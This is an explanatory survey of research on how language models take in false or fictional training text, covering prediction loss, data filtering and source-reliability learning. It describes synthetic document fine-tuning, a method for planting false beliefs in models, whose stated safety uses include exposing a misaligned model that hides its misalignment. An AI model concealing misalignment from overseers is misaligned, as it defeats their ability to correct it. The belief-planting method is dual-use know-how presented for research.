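# Whether language models can retain and recall false or fictional training material without accepting it as fact

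## How language models take in text, and what counts as believing it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. The collection includes encyclopaedias, news and textbooks, but also novels, satire, hoaxes, forged documents and honest mistakes. Developers filter out some of this, but nobody labels every sentence as true or false before training. The model may retain nothing usable from the false or fictional material, retain it and reproduce it on request while treating it as fiction or error, or accept it as fact and reason from it.

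Models generally remember the story of a famous novel and treat it as fiction. A current chatbot can recount how Elizabeth Bennet turns down Mr Darcy's first proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* and later accepts him, and it will also say that she never existed. *OWL* (2025), a test of recall across world literature, hides a character's name in a passage and asks the model to supply it. Models did well on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but scored near zero on less prominent works. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests whether a model takes a character for a real person by giving it a line such as "Is Sherlock Holmes real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) assembled 146 real, fictional and newly invented entities for a similar measurement,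 including Holmes and Elizabeth Bennet.

A language model can recount a novel's plot without making an error. *About the Unreal* (2025) explains that a listener has to interpret the sentence "Superman is strong" relative to a fictional context, and that the sentence is accurate within that context. The frame around a claim, such as a novel, a report about a hoax, or a warning, tells people how to interpret the claim. Whether a frame does the same for a language model depends first on how the model learns.

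### Predicting text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training compares this forecast with the token that the text really contains. The measure of error, the loss, adds up over the text:

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

Suppose the text reads "Elizabeth Bennet married Mr Darcy" and the model has seen everything but the last word. Giving "Darcy" a probability of 0.9 (treating the name as one token) adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection.

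The formula for the training loss has no term for truth. When a model is trained on an article claiming that a film crew staged the Moon landing, it lowers its loss by predicting the article's next false sentence, and predicting a correction instead would raise the loss. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined books including *A Game of Thrones* and a guide to building a model railway, and the loss is calculated the same way for both.

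Training may still give a model some reason to keep track of truth. It helps, in predicting a novel, to notice that the text is a novel, and the rules of arithmetic predict far more sums than rote memory could. But any such tracking is a by-product, and there is some evidence on when it fails to appear. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then weighed the correct solution against every wrong one that his error generator could have produced:

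share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, the largest of the four models in the main experiment (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%, and the smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution. With errors that followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, no model preferred the correct solution. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

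One possible explanation is compression. A token's loss, −log p, is also the length of the code needed to store it, so lowering the loss means finding a shorter description of the text, and a consistent false rule is about as short to describe as a true one. Krestnikov began from this idea, but the two experiments he built to confirm it measured something else, and he now offers it only as motivation. One false rule that was built differently also lost to the truth, with the correct solution getting a 55.6% share at the largest model size. The study is a single-author preprint on models far smaller than commercial ones, so its exact figures should be treated with caution. Its main contrast still fits the formula, since training on prediction alone does little to make a model reject a falsehood that is as regular as the truth.

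Models also produce falsehoods that are not in their training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that fitting the distribution of text leads to errors even when the training text contains none. They use the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The model then generates errors at least roughly twice as often as this classifier misclassifies statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier must fail on those it has not learned, and the model must sometimes generate wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the result implies errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

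A model's wrong answer may be a guess, which complicates any study of what models absorb from false text. To trace a falsehood to its source, an experimenter does better to choose a specific one, train a model on it, and look for it in the model's answers.

### Training and the prompt

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it can use the same loss as pretraining. Developers use it for purposes such as turning a base model into an assistant that answers questions. Both stages change the model's parameters, so whatever it learns in them is available in every later conversation.

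Information in the prompt, the text a model is given when it is used, does not change the model's parameters and is lost when the conversation ends. *NanoKnow* (2026) separates knowledge stored in the parameters from knowledge supplied in the prompt, using nanochat, a family of small open models. In a closed-book test, the models answered from their parameters, and larger models did better. In an open-book test, the prompt also contained a passage with the answer. Every model improved greatly, and the smaller ones improved most. Even with the passage, the models were more accurate on questions whose answers had also appeared in their pretraining text, so stored knowledge affects how well a model uses information in the prompt.

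A false claim can reach a model through its prompt or its parameters, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Believe It or Not*. They had one model write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), each as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective. Claims planted this way guided the model's answers, but the model tended to abandon them when challenged. The researchers also changed the parameters, mainly with a method that supplies much of the evidence on how models handle false training material.

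### Planting a claim with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) fine-tunes a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues described the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (April 2025), building on a document generator from earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Marks and colleagues. They had safety uses in mind. False beliefs about how to make a weapon might displace dangerous knowledge, and false beliefs about its surroundings might lead a misaligned model to reveal that it is misaligned. One of their test claims was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F.

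1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Extract the key facts from it. For each one, have a language model list the kinds of document that might mention it, such as a recipe, a news article or a textbook chapter, then sketch particular documents of each kind and write them out.
3. Have a model criticise and revise each document, for realism and for agreement with the universe context.
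4. Train the target model on the documents as if they were more pretraining text.

The first step supplies detail and keeps the documents consistent with one another. A bare claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law does not settle whether the year would have a different length, and documents that gave conflicting answers to such questions would undermine one another. Wang and colleagues at first credited much of the method's strength to the revision step, but then found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

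Slocum and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They put a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss. Without these measures, the model tended to bring up the planted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The method has since been used to teach models material that their developers endorse. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) apply it between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, using documents that discuss the developer's specification of how the model should behave.

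Wang and colleagues compared synthetic documents with real news articles about true events that the model had not yet seen, matched for total length, and found that the two taught the model about equally well. This gives some support for using SDF as a stand-in for pretraining. But the documents in an SDF corpus all support the same claim, and the model reads them close together after all its other training, whereas a hoax on the open web usually appears alongside debunkings and jokes about it. SDF experiments are therefore better evidence of what training can make a model accept than of what ordinary pretraining has made it accept.

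### What researchers mean by belief

Wang and colleagues loosely define a model as believing a claim if it acts as though the claim were true across many different situations. They add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. The definition relies on behaviour because asking a model whether it believes something only produces another output, which may conflict with the next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can assume an animal has some basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's drives, if it has any, are in dispute. In a pure conversation, there is also no clear line between what a model does and what it says, so an observer who finds a contradiction has no obvious way to tell which statement the model "really" believes.

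Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think a system has certain beliefs and desires if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They think belief requires nothing more. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this idea in three domains, which were screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases per domain. From some of a model's answers about a case, they inferred its degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the remaining answers. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. It therefore seems reasonable to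 say that capable models have beliefs, at least as a summary of how they behave. However, the test used uncertain cases described in the prompt, and models could behave differently with falsehoods they learned in training.

Slocum and colleagues supply the most detailed standard for those. They measure "belief depth", the degree to which a planted claim behaves like a fact that the model learned in ordinary pretraining, and they use three criteria:

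- **Generality.** The model uses the claim in related tasks that do not mention it. After training on the cake claim, does it write 450°F into the code for a smart oven, or let the higher heat affect an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget?
- **Robustness.** The claim survives challenge. The researchers tell the model that someone has just trained it on something false, ask it to find the error in a text that repeats the claim, let it reason at greater length, or set a second model to argue against it over four turns.
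- **Internal representation.** The model's internal activity on the claim resembles its activity on true statements. A truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true from false statements by this activity, provides the test.

A model that believed *Pride and Prejudice* by these criteria would list Mr Darcy's estate among Derbyshire houses to visit, and would defend including it if a user objected.

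For the behavioural tests, another language model judges whether each answer fits the planted claim or the true one, and the researchers drop answers that don't clearly fit either. A model that hedged on most questions and gave the false answer on the rest would therefore receive a high score. A model might also act as if a claim were true without storing it as true, and the third criterion guards against this. The tests can also give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the inverse cube law, and it used that law to solve a physics problem but picked out the real law when it saw descriptions of both.

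### What the definition leaves open

Belief depth measures whether a model treats a planted falsehood the way it treats a fact such as the boiling point of water. A sceptic who thinks models believe nothing could accept every measurement without changing their mind. Smolin and Wilder explicitly set aside whether interpretationism is right about the nature of belief. Comparing how a model treats falsehoods and facts may be enough for questions about false training material, because the practical worry is that a model will use a falsehood as it uses its ordinary knowledge.

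The criterion of internal representation is harder to interpret when a probe can tell planted claims from genuine knowledge than when it can't. The model may be storing the planted claims as false, or the probe may have picked up some quirk of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues caution that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief".

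It is also unclear what would hold the belief. A model writing as Dr Watson will state that Holmes lives in Baker Street, and that belief could belong to the underlying model, to the single conversation, or to the character it is playing. Smolin and Wilder studied part of this problem by letting a model reason about a case, splitting the conversation into branches, and measuring the belief in each. The inferred beliefs shifted meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so partway through a conversation a model may hold a belief, in their sense, that it would not show at the start.

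## Discarding, compartmenting and accepting training material

Suppose, as an illustration, that a model's training text includes an alternate-history novel in which the French government moves to Lyon after a war and stays there. The model also reads in many other places that the capital of France is Paris. Training on the novel can have three outcomes:

- **Discarding.** The novel leaves no usable content in the model, because developers filtered it out or because training on it had too little effect.
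- **Compartmenting.** The model stores the novel's version and can recall it, but uses it as true only within the world of the novel.
- **Acceptance.** The model uses the claim as true in answers and reasoning that do not mention the novel.

The belief-depth criteria of Slocum and colleagues measure acceptance. Without a test of recall, they cannot distinguish a model that has compartmented a claim from one that never learned it, because neither will use the claim in an unrelated task.

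### Four tests and what they predict

| Test | Discarding | Compartmenting | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall within the frame: "In the novel, what is the capital of France?" | Does not know, or guesses | Lyon | Lyon |
| Plain factual question: "What is the capital of France?" | Paris | Paris | Lyon |
| Task that depends on the claim: "Plan a day trip to the French parliament." | Trip to Paris | Trip to Paris | Trip to Lyon |
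| Direct question about truth: "Is Lyon the capital of France?" | No | No | Yes |

No single row separates all three outcomes, so a researcher who runs only one test can easily reach a wrong answer. A model that treats the novel as fiction will answer "Lyon" when asked about the novel, and a researcher who asks nothing else may report that the model believes the story. If the researcher asks only the plain question, the same model will answer "Paris", and the researcher may conclude that it retained nothing from the novel.

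A model's answer to a direct question can conflict with what it does elsewhere, even though asking directly seems the most natural test of belief. This happened with the model that Wang and colleagues trained on an inverse cube law of gravity.

The table also assumes that the model knows the true answer from other sources. If no other text mentions the subject of a claim, a model that discarded the claim can only guess, but its guesses could score well above chance even on material it had never seen. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, against 25% for choosing at random. They then showed three language models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions.

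Mixed cases are common enough to plan for. A model may store a claim too weakly to produce it unaided but still pick it out of a list. It may accept the claim in one setting and reject it in another, as with the inverse cube law. It may also answer "Paris" nine times out of ten and "Lyon" the tenth time, and a researcher who asks only once will miss that variation. Reporting a rate for each test is safer than giving a single verdict on whether the model believes the claim.

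### When the training loss rewards using the frame

Simple arithmetic shows when training should produce compartmenting. Suppose 1,000 training passages contain the words "The capital of France is". In 100 of them, all from the novel, the next word is "Lyon". In the other 900, which are factual, it is "Paris".

A model that ignores the frame has to make the same forecast every time. Its best choice is to match the frequencies, with a probability of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The mean loss on that word is then

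−(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) ≈ 0.325 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Each novel passage costs about 2.30 nats and each factual one about 0.105, so the novel accounts for roughly 70% of the total despite supplying a tenth of the passages. A model that uses the frame can give A a probability near 1 in the novel and B a probability near 1 elsewhere, and its loss approaches zero. Training on this mixture therefore pushes the model towards compartmenting. The same pressure could teach a model to discount sources that are often wrong.

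The loss has no term for truth, so the arithmetic would be the same if the 100 passages were accurate and the 900 were false, and the model would compartment the accurate passages.

The benefit of learning the distinction depends on the share of training passages that come from the novel. If only one in 1,000 did, ignoring the frame would increase the loss by about 0.008 nats per passage, and the pressure to learn it would be weak.

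The frame also has to be visible before the claim, because the model predicts each token from earlier tokens. Suppose 50 of the 100 novel passages gave no sign of being fiction. Even the best forecast would then have a mean loss of about 0.196 nats, and the model would assign "Lyon" a probability of about 5% in passages that looked factual. Labels on training documents are one way to make the frame visible.

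In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained a model with 330 million parameters on ordinary web pages plus twice as much text from pages whose words they had shuffled into random order. On average over whole documents, it predicted ordinary web text better than a model trained on the ordinary pages alone. It lost this advantage on the first token of a document, where it had no earlier text to show whether the document was shuffled. By the same reasoning, a correction in the last paragraph of an article comes too late to help a model predict a false sentence in the first.

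Using the frame takes capacity too. Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of this, a linear network that learns from several sources of data at once, each with its own pattern. The lowest error the network can reach is

Σ σⱼ² (over j > r) + noise

Here r is the network's rank, which limits how many independent patterns it can hold, and σⱼ is the strength of the jth strongest pattern. If r is at least the number of patterns, the sum is zero and the network handles every source without interference. A smaller network loses the weakest patterns. Other things being equal, those come from the rarest sources, so a small network would discard the novel where a larger one would compartment it.

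The result holds only if inputs from different sources never overlap, which corresponds to a frame that is always perfectly visible. The researchers offer it as an after-the-fact explanation of what they saw in transformers, the much more complicated networks behind current language models.

If the training set contains only the 100 passages from the novel, a model that always outputs "Lyon" and a model that outputs "Lyon" in the novel and "Paris" everywhere else both have a loss near zero, so the loss no longer favours compartmenting. The outcome depends on what the model had learned beforehand and on how much the changes to its parameters affect its output in other contexts. A pretrained model would start with "Paris", but nothing in the 100 passages would correct it if "Lyon" began to appear in ordinary answers.

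Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is close to this situation. Training on the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed in would seldom penalise the spillover, since few random pages mention the temperature for baking a cake.

### Filtering material out before training

Developers can also try to prevent a model from retaining material by removing it before training. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon, as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The text was mostly accurate science, so the study shows how filtering affects a model's knowledge, whether or not that knowledge is true.

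They had a language model extract technical terms from research papers on the unwanted topics, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage that used more scientific text. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier, which could clear them. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full collection and some on filtered versions. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, so any difference in knowledge should come from the filtering.

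To limit guessing, the researchers dropped the 405 questions that models had answered from the options alone. They also ran a cloze test, which shows the model the question without the options and separately measures the probability it assigns to each answer.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze test (chance is 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Multiple choice, guessable questions removed (chance is 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% |
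| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model did no better than chance on the cloze test, while its general abilities barely changed. Its multiple-choice score stayed well above chance, which could reflect leftover knowledge or shortcuts that the researchers had not caught. To check whether filtering had simply left the models less used to multiple-choice questions, they gave the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two percentage points, so the gap remained. However, the experiment used a modest model that knew fairly little even without filtering, so it shows the removal of only a modest amount of knowledge.

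The filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, a summary from one of the groups involved, says the filtered model scored close to random chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. The post suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because models perform best when they combine stored knowledge with the prompt, which agrees with what *NanoKnow* found. Filtering a hoax out of training would not stop a model from repeating it if a search tool placed it in the prompt.

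Discarded material can also return through later training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the unwanted biology, and the models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. *DETER* (2026), which filtered medical text out of pretraining for models of up to about 1 billion parameters, found that the material can return with much less training. At the largest size, the filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on the subject after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers.

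The two results may be compatible, because a model's loss on medical text can fall as it learns the vocabulary and style of the papers, well before it can answer hard questions about them. They also concern different subjects and model sizes. Either way, discarding describes what a model has now, and we can infer little from it about how hard it would be to teach the material again.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their filtered models false biology, rather than only leaving them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the papers in two ways. One version swapped names, numbers and technical terms for plausible but wrong ones, and the other replaced the content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final stage of pretraining, which often *raised* the models' scores on questions about the true facts.

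The researchers found this unexpected. They suspect that text about biology, even when false, helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced no coherent set of false beliefs, the problem that the universe context in SDF is meant to solve. From the scores alone, a researcher could have concluded that the models had learned true biology from false documents.

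A filter like this one works because papers on dangerous viruses use distinctive words. False claims usually have no distinctive words to filter on. For example, "The capital of France is Lyon" shares all but one of its words with the true sentence. A blocklist that catches a hoax will also catch the articles debunking it. A filter for falsehood would have to determine whether each claim is true and whether the surrounding text presents it as true.

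It might also have to work on parts of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which also used medical knowledge as its test case, found that models can learn effectively from short stretches of text within documents. Removing whole documents to catch such stretches discards a lot of harmless text. A mostly accurate history of France with one invented battle would pose the same problem.

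### The case for keeping bad data

Some researchers argue that developers should keep certain kinds of bad data, because a model that has never encountered something may be unable to recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and they trained two models at each level.

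Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. A network has fewer dimensions than concepts to represent, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| (over j ≠ i)

Each v is a direction of length 1, so E is 0 if a concept overlaps with no other and 1 if it shares another's direction exactly. In tiny networks that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of the rare patterns reduced the difference. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on more of it should have a direction for it that overlaps less with other concepts, and suppressing that direction should do less damage to everything else.

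The 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made most treatments work better. The table gives toxicity scores for one of the two test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
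| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text. Weak steering did little harm, but strong steering raised the loss of the model trained with 4chan text from 2.62 to 3.23, making it substantially worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of steering peaked when around 10% of the training data was 4chan text. Li and colleagues say the right share for other models has to be found by experiment.

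Toxic text such as an insult is usually recognisable from its words, while a false statement about the capital of France reads like a true one. A model that had read many hoaxes might develop a clearer representation of hoaxes as a kind of text, but Li and colleagues did not test that. They leave the question of whether their results extend beyond toxicity to future work.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction that would reconcile their results with these. They suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but works poorly against general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without specific knowledge. On this view, removing a few documents could keep a model from learning one specific hoax, while a general ability to spot hoaxes might depend on having read some. The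 distinction is a hypothesis, and they did not test whether the ability to spot hoaxes depends on having read them.

A second argument for keeping bad data is that large models make better use of it than small ones. Mohri and colleagues took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. Adding documents made of random letter strings did little lasting harm to the larger models. They benefited from pages with shuffled words, which still show which words tend to appear together.

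The researchers estimate that training on the whole unfiltered archive would begin to beat training on data selected by one standard filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important for developers with less computing power.

These filters select text by traits such as language, repetition and writing quality, and the researchers scored models mainly by how well they predicted other text. The experiments therefore do not show whether a model trained on everything accepts more false claims. Mohri and colleagues single out falsehood as a likely exception. They think a large model can recognise strange inputs and handle them separately, but that models cope badly with wrong answers to ordinary inputs. They expect that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong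 capital, but they did not test this.

They reply that such text is rare. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Medical genetics had the highest rate of contradiction, with an average of 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones. They found no contradicting documents in world religions.

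This was a brief check that relied on keyword searches and a model's judgement, and exam questions tend to concern settled facts. The results could be very different for popular misconceptions. Krestnikov points to TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat falsehoods common among people. If most pages repeat a misconception, the 900 passages in the earlier example would be the false ones, and a model trained on all 1,000 would learn the falsehood as its default answer.

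## Whether models learn to discount unreliable sources

If most web pages repeat a misconception, a model could still learn the truth by giving those pages less weight than the few that correct them. The training loss can reward this when texts show where they come from and some sources are wrong more often than others. This would protect a model against a new hoax only if the model also discounted claims from unreliable sources that nothing else in the training text confirms or denies.

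Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models learn to discount unreliable sources. Their work first circulated in 2023, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits the finding both to them and to a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues.

### An experiment with source tags

The researchers chose 4,000 famous people and six facts about each, such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They replaced most of the names with random aliases and wrote two kinds of training document. Question-and-answer documents used only the alias, as in a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Definitions linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

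Each definition began with a source tag, which marks where a text comes from or how reliable it is. The tags were random six-character strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them beforehand. The researchers then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

1. In stage 1, the model trained on definitions and questions, each as a separate document. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the other tag never did. One might say that abc was Socrates, for example, while an answer placed abc in the UK.
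2. In stage 2, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. The tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable.

| Stage | Tag on the definitions | People | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | 1,000 | Yes, and the answers agree |
| 1 | Unreliable | 1,000 | Yes, and the answers disagree |
| 2 | Reliable | 320 | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | 320 | None |
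| 2 | New | 320 | None |

After stage 2, the researchers asked all six questions about each new alias. They counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition, whatever the definition's tag, so a higher score meant the model had accepted more of the definitions. They ran the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new tags, aliases and groups of people.

The model scored higher on aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag than on those with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences in learning "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, although overall accuracy on that test was lower.

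Stage 2 contained no questions to answer, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently. Stage 1 had changed how the model learned from later text. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, usually relies on an algorithm designed for the purpose, but here it came from ordinary training.

Even in stage 1, the model did not fully discount unreliable definitions. It did slightly worse on aliases with these definitions than on aliases that had questions but no definition. It had therefore absorbed some of the false definitions, although five training answers about each alias contradicted them.

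### Equal training loss, unequal use

Within each stage, the training loss was almost identical for reliable and unreliable definitions, so the model probably did not ignore the unreliable text. The discount appeared only when the model answered questions, and training loss alone would not have revealed it.

However, equal loss is only indirect evidence that the model retained both kinds of definition equally well. A direct test would give the model the tag and alias and ask for the name. The experiment's questions gave only the alias, so they measured whether the model used the definitions. Training loss is also measured while the model is still training on the documents, and later training could make it forget one kind of definition faster than the other.

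A model can also reproduce a text without being able to use the information in it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which they trained models on invented biographies, each given in only one fixed wording. The models memorised the biographies but could answer almost no questions about them, even after fine-tuning on similar questions about other people. The unreliable definitions may have been stored similarly, as strings of words poorly connected to anything else.

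The experiment therefore shows reduced acceptance, which is a weaker result than compartmenting. A model that had compartmented the definition of abc could report that an unreliable source had called abc Socrates, and would still not rely on the claim. A low score on questions about abc does not show that the model could do either.

### What the effect depends on

Most real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers varied how well the tags predicted reliability. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and accepted definitions based on whether they agreed with the answers. The tags had more effect as they became more informative.

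When the tags were 95% predictive, the model accepted false definitions under the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions under the mostly unreliable one. The tag had more influence than the answers about the alias in the training data. If models treat real sources this way, they would be more likely to accept an occasional falsehood from a trusted publication than the same falsehood from a disreputable site, and less likely to accept a true report if it appeared on the disreputable site.

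The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters in the Pythia family. The researchers expected this, because a model can detect that a definition is wrong only if it has already learned something about the person. A model that has not learned where Socrates lived has no basis for detecting an error in a definition that places him in the UK. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, but the results for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, were much less clear.

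The effect depended heavily on the order of words within a definition, and was clear only when the name came last. When the name came before the alias, the model generally could not work back from the alias to the name. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came after both alias and name, the effect was weak on ordinary questions and absent when the researchers asked for the name. A tag in that position comes too late to help the model predict the claim, as does a correction at the end of an article.

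Stage 2 included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen before. When asked for the names behind aliases, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag, and nobody has explained why. When the researchers trained on both stages' documents together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The two-stage experiment therefore supports the claim that a model learns more from a reliable source than from an unreliable one, but it does not show that a model learns more from a reliable source than from an unfamiliar one.

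Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the basic effect with questions about films and books, in a small transformer trained from scratch on a number puzzle, and in an image network trained on grids of handwritten digits. These results suggest that the effect is fairly general, but all the datasets were artificial. The researchers say an important next step is to test it on the data that real language models train on.

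### Gradient alignment

One of their two proposed mechanisms concerns how learning a definition changes the model's answers. The gradient of a loss records how quickly the loss would change as each parameter changed. In plain gradient descent, a small training step of size η on a definition changes the loss on a related question by approximately

change in question loss ≈ −η (∇Def · ∇QA)

where ∇Def and ∇QA are the gradients for the definition and the question. If they point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the definition also makes the matching answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the product is zero, and the model can learn the definition with almost no effect on its answer. This would explain how two sets of definitions can have the same training loss and differ in use.

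Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that stage 1 moves the model to a region where the gradients are better aligned for the reliable tag. Training on small random batches of examples tends to favour parameters for which the gradients of different examples agree. Aligning a false definition with its questions would make the answers worse, so training has less reason to do it. To test the idea, they computed the average alignment

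alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ)

n is the number of definitions, k is the number of questions about each, and ρ measures the similarity of two gradients. For example, ρ can be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

They applied this measure to the stage 2 definitions before the model had trained on any of them. The cosine was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so the model was already set to learn more from them. The squared distance between gradients, a different measure, showed either no difference or a difference in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute this to longer gradients for definitions with the reliable tag.

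The tendency of training to align gradients should weaken as batches get larger. In a separate experiment with a single stage of training, the effect shrank as batch size increased, and it practically vanished when every step used the whole dataset. But the model's accuracy also fell on every group of questions, so the larger batches may just have made it learn less. The measurements reasonably support alignment as part of the mechanism, but the cause of the alignment remains uncertain.

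### Selective retrieval and the failed probe

The other proposal is selective retrieval. During stage 1, the model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different places and learn to draw on the reliable ones when answering. In stage 2, it would store new definitions in the same places as earlier ones with the same tag, so it would still retrieve those with the reliable tag more often. Both mechanisms could operate together, since alignment describes how training produces the effect and selective retrieval describes how the parameters implement it.

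In the simplest version of selective retrieval, the model reads a question about an alias such as xyz, retrieves the tag that came with its definition, and uses or ignores the definition accordingly. The model's internal activity would then have to represent the tag while the model worked on the answer. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the tag from this activity. The probe failed when the definitions used the standard word order of tag, alias and name. Another probe, trained to predict whether the alias had been defined at all, also failed.

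The linear probe's failure to find the tag is evidence that the model does not check the tag when it answers. The model still discounted the unreliable source, although the information needed for such a check was apparently missing. This is not proof, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. The same method did succeed when definitions began with the alias, followed by the tag. Training on that order directly teaches the model to predict the tag from the alias, which probably explains the difference.

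The researchers consider a refined version more plausible, in which the model looks up an alias only where it stores reliable definitions and retrieves noise if the alias isn't there. They acknowledge that it is unclear why a probe would not detect the difference between a definition and noise.

The failed probe is discouraging for compartmenting because the model in this experiment seems to have discounted unreliable sources while learning, without keeping a record of the source that it could use later. A person who doubts a story because it came from a tabloid can usually remember where it came from, and can reconsider if the tabloid turns out to be right.

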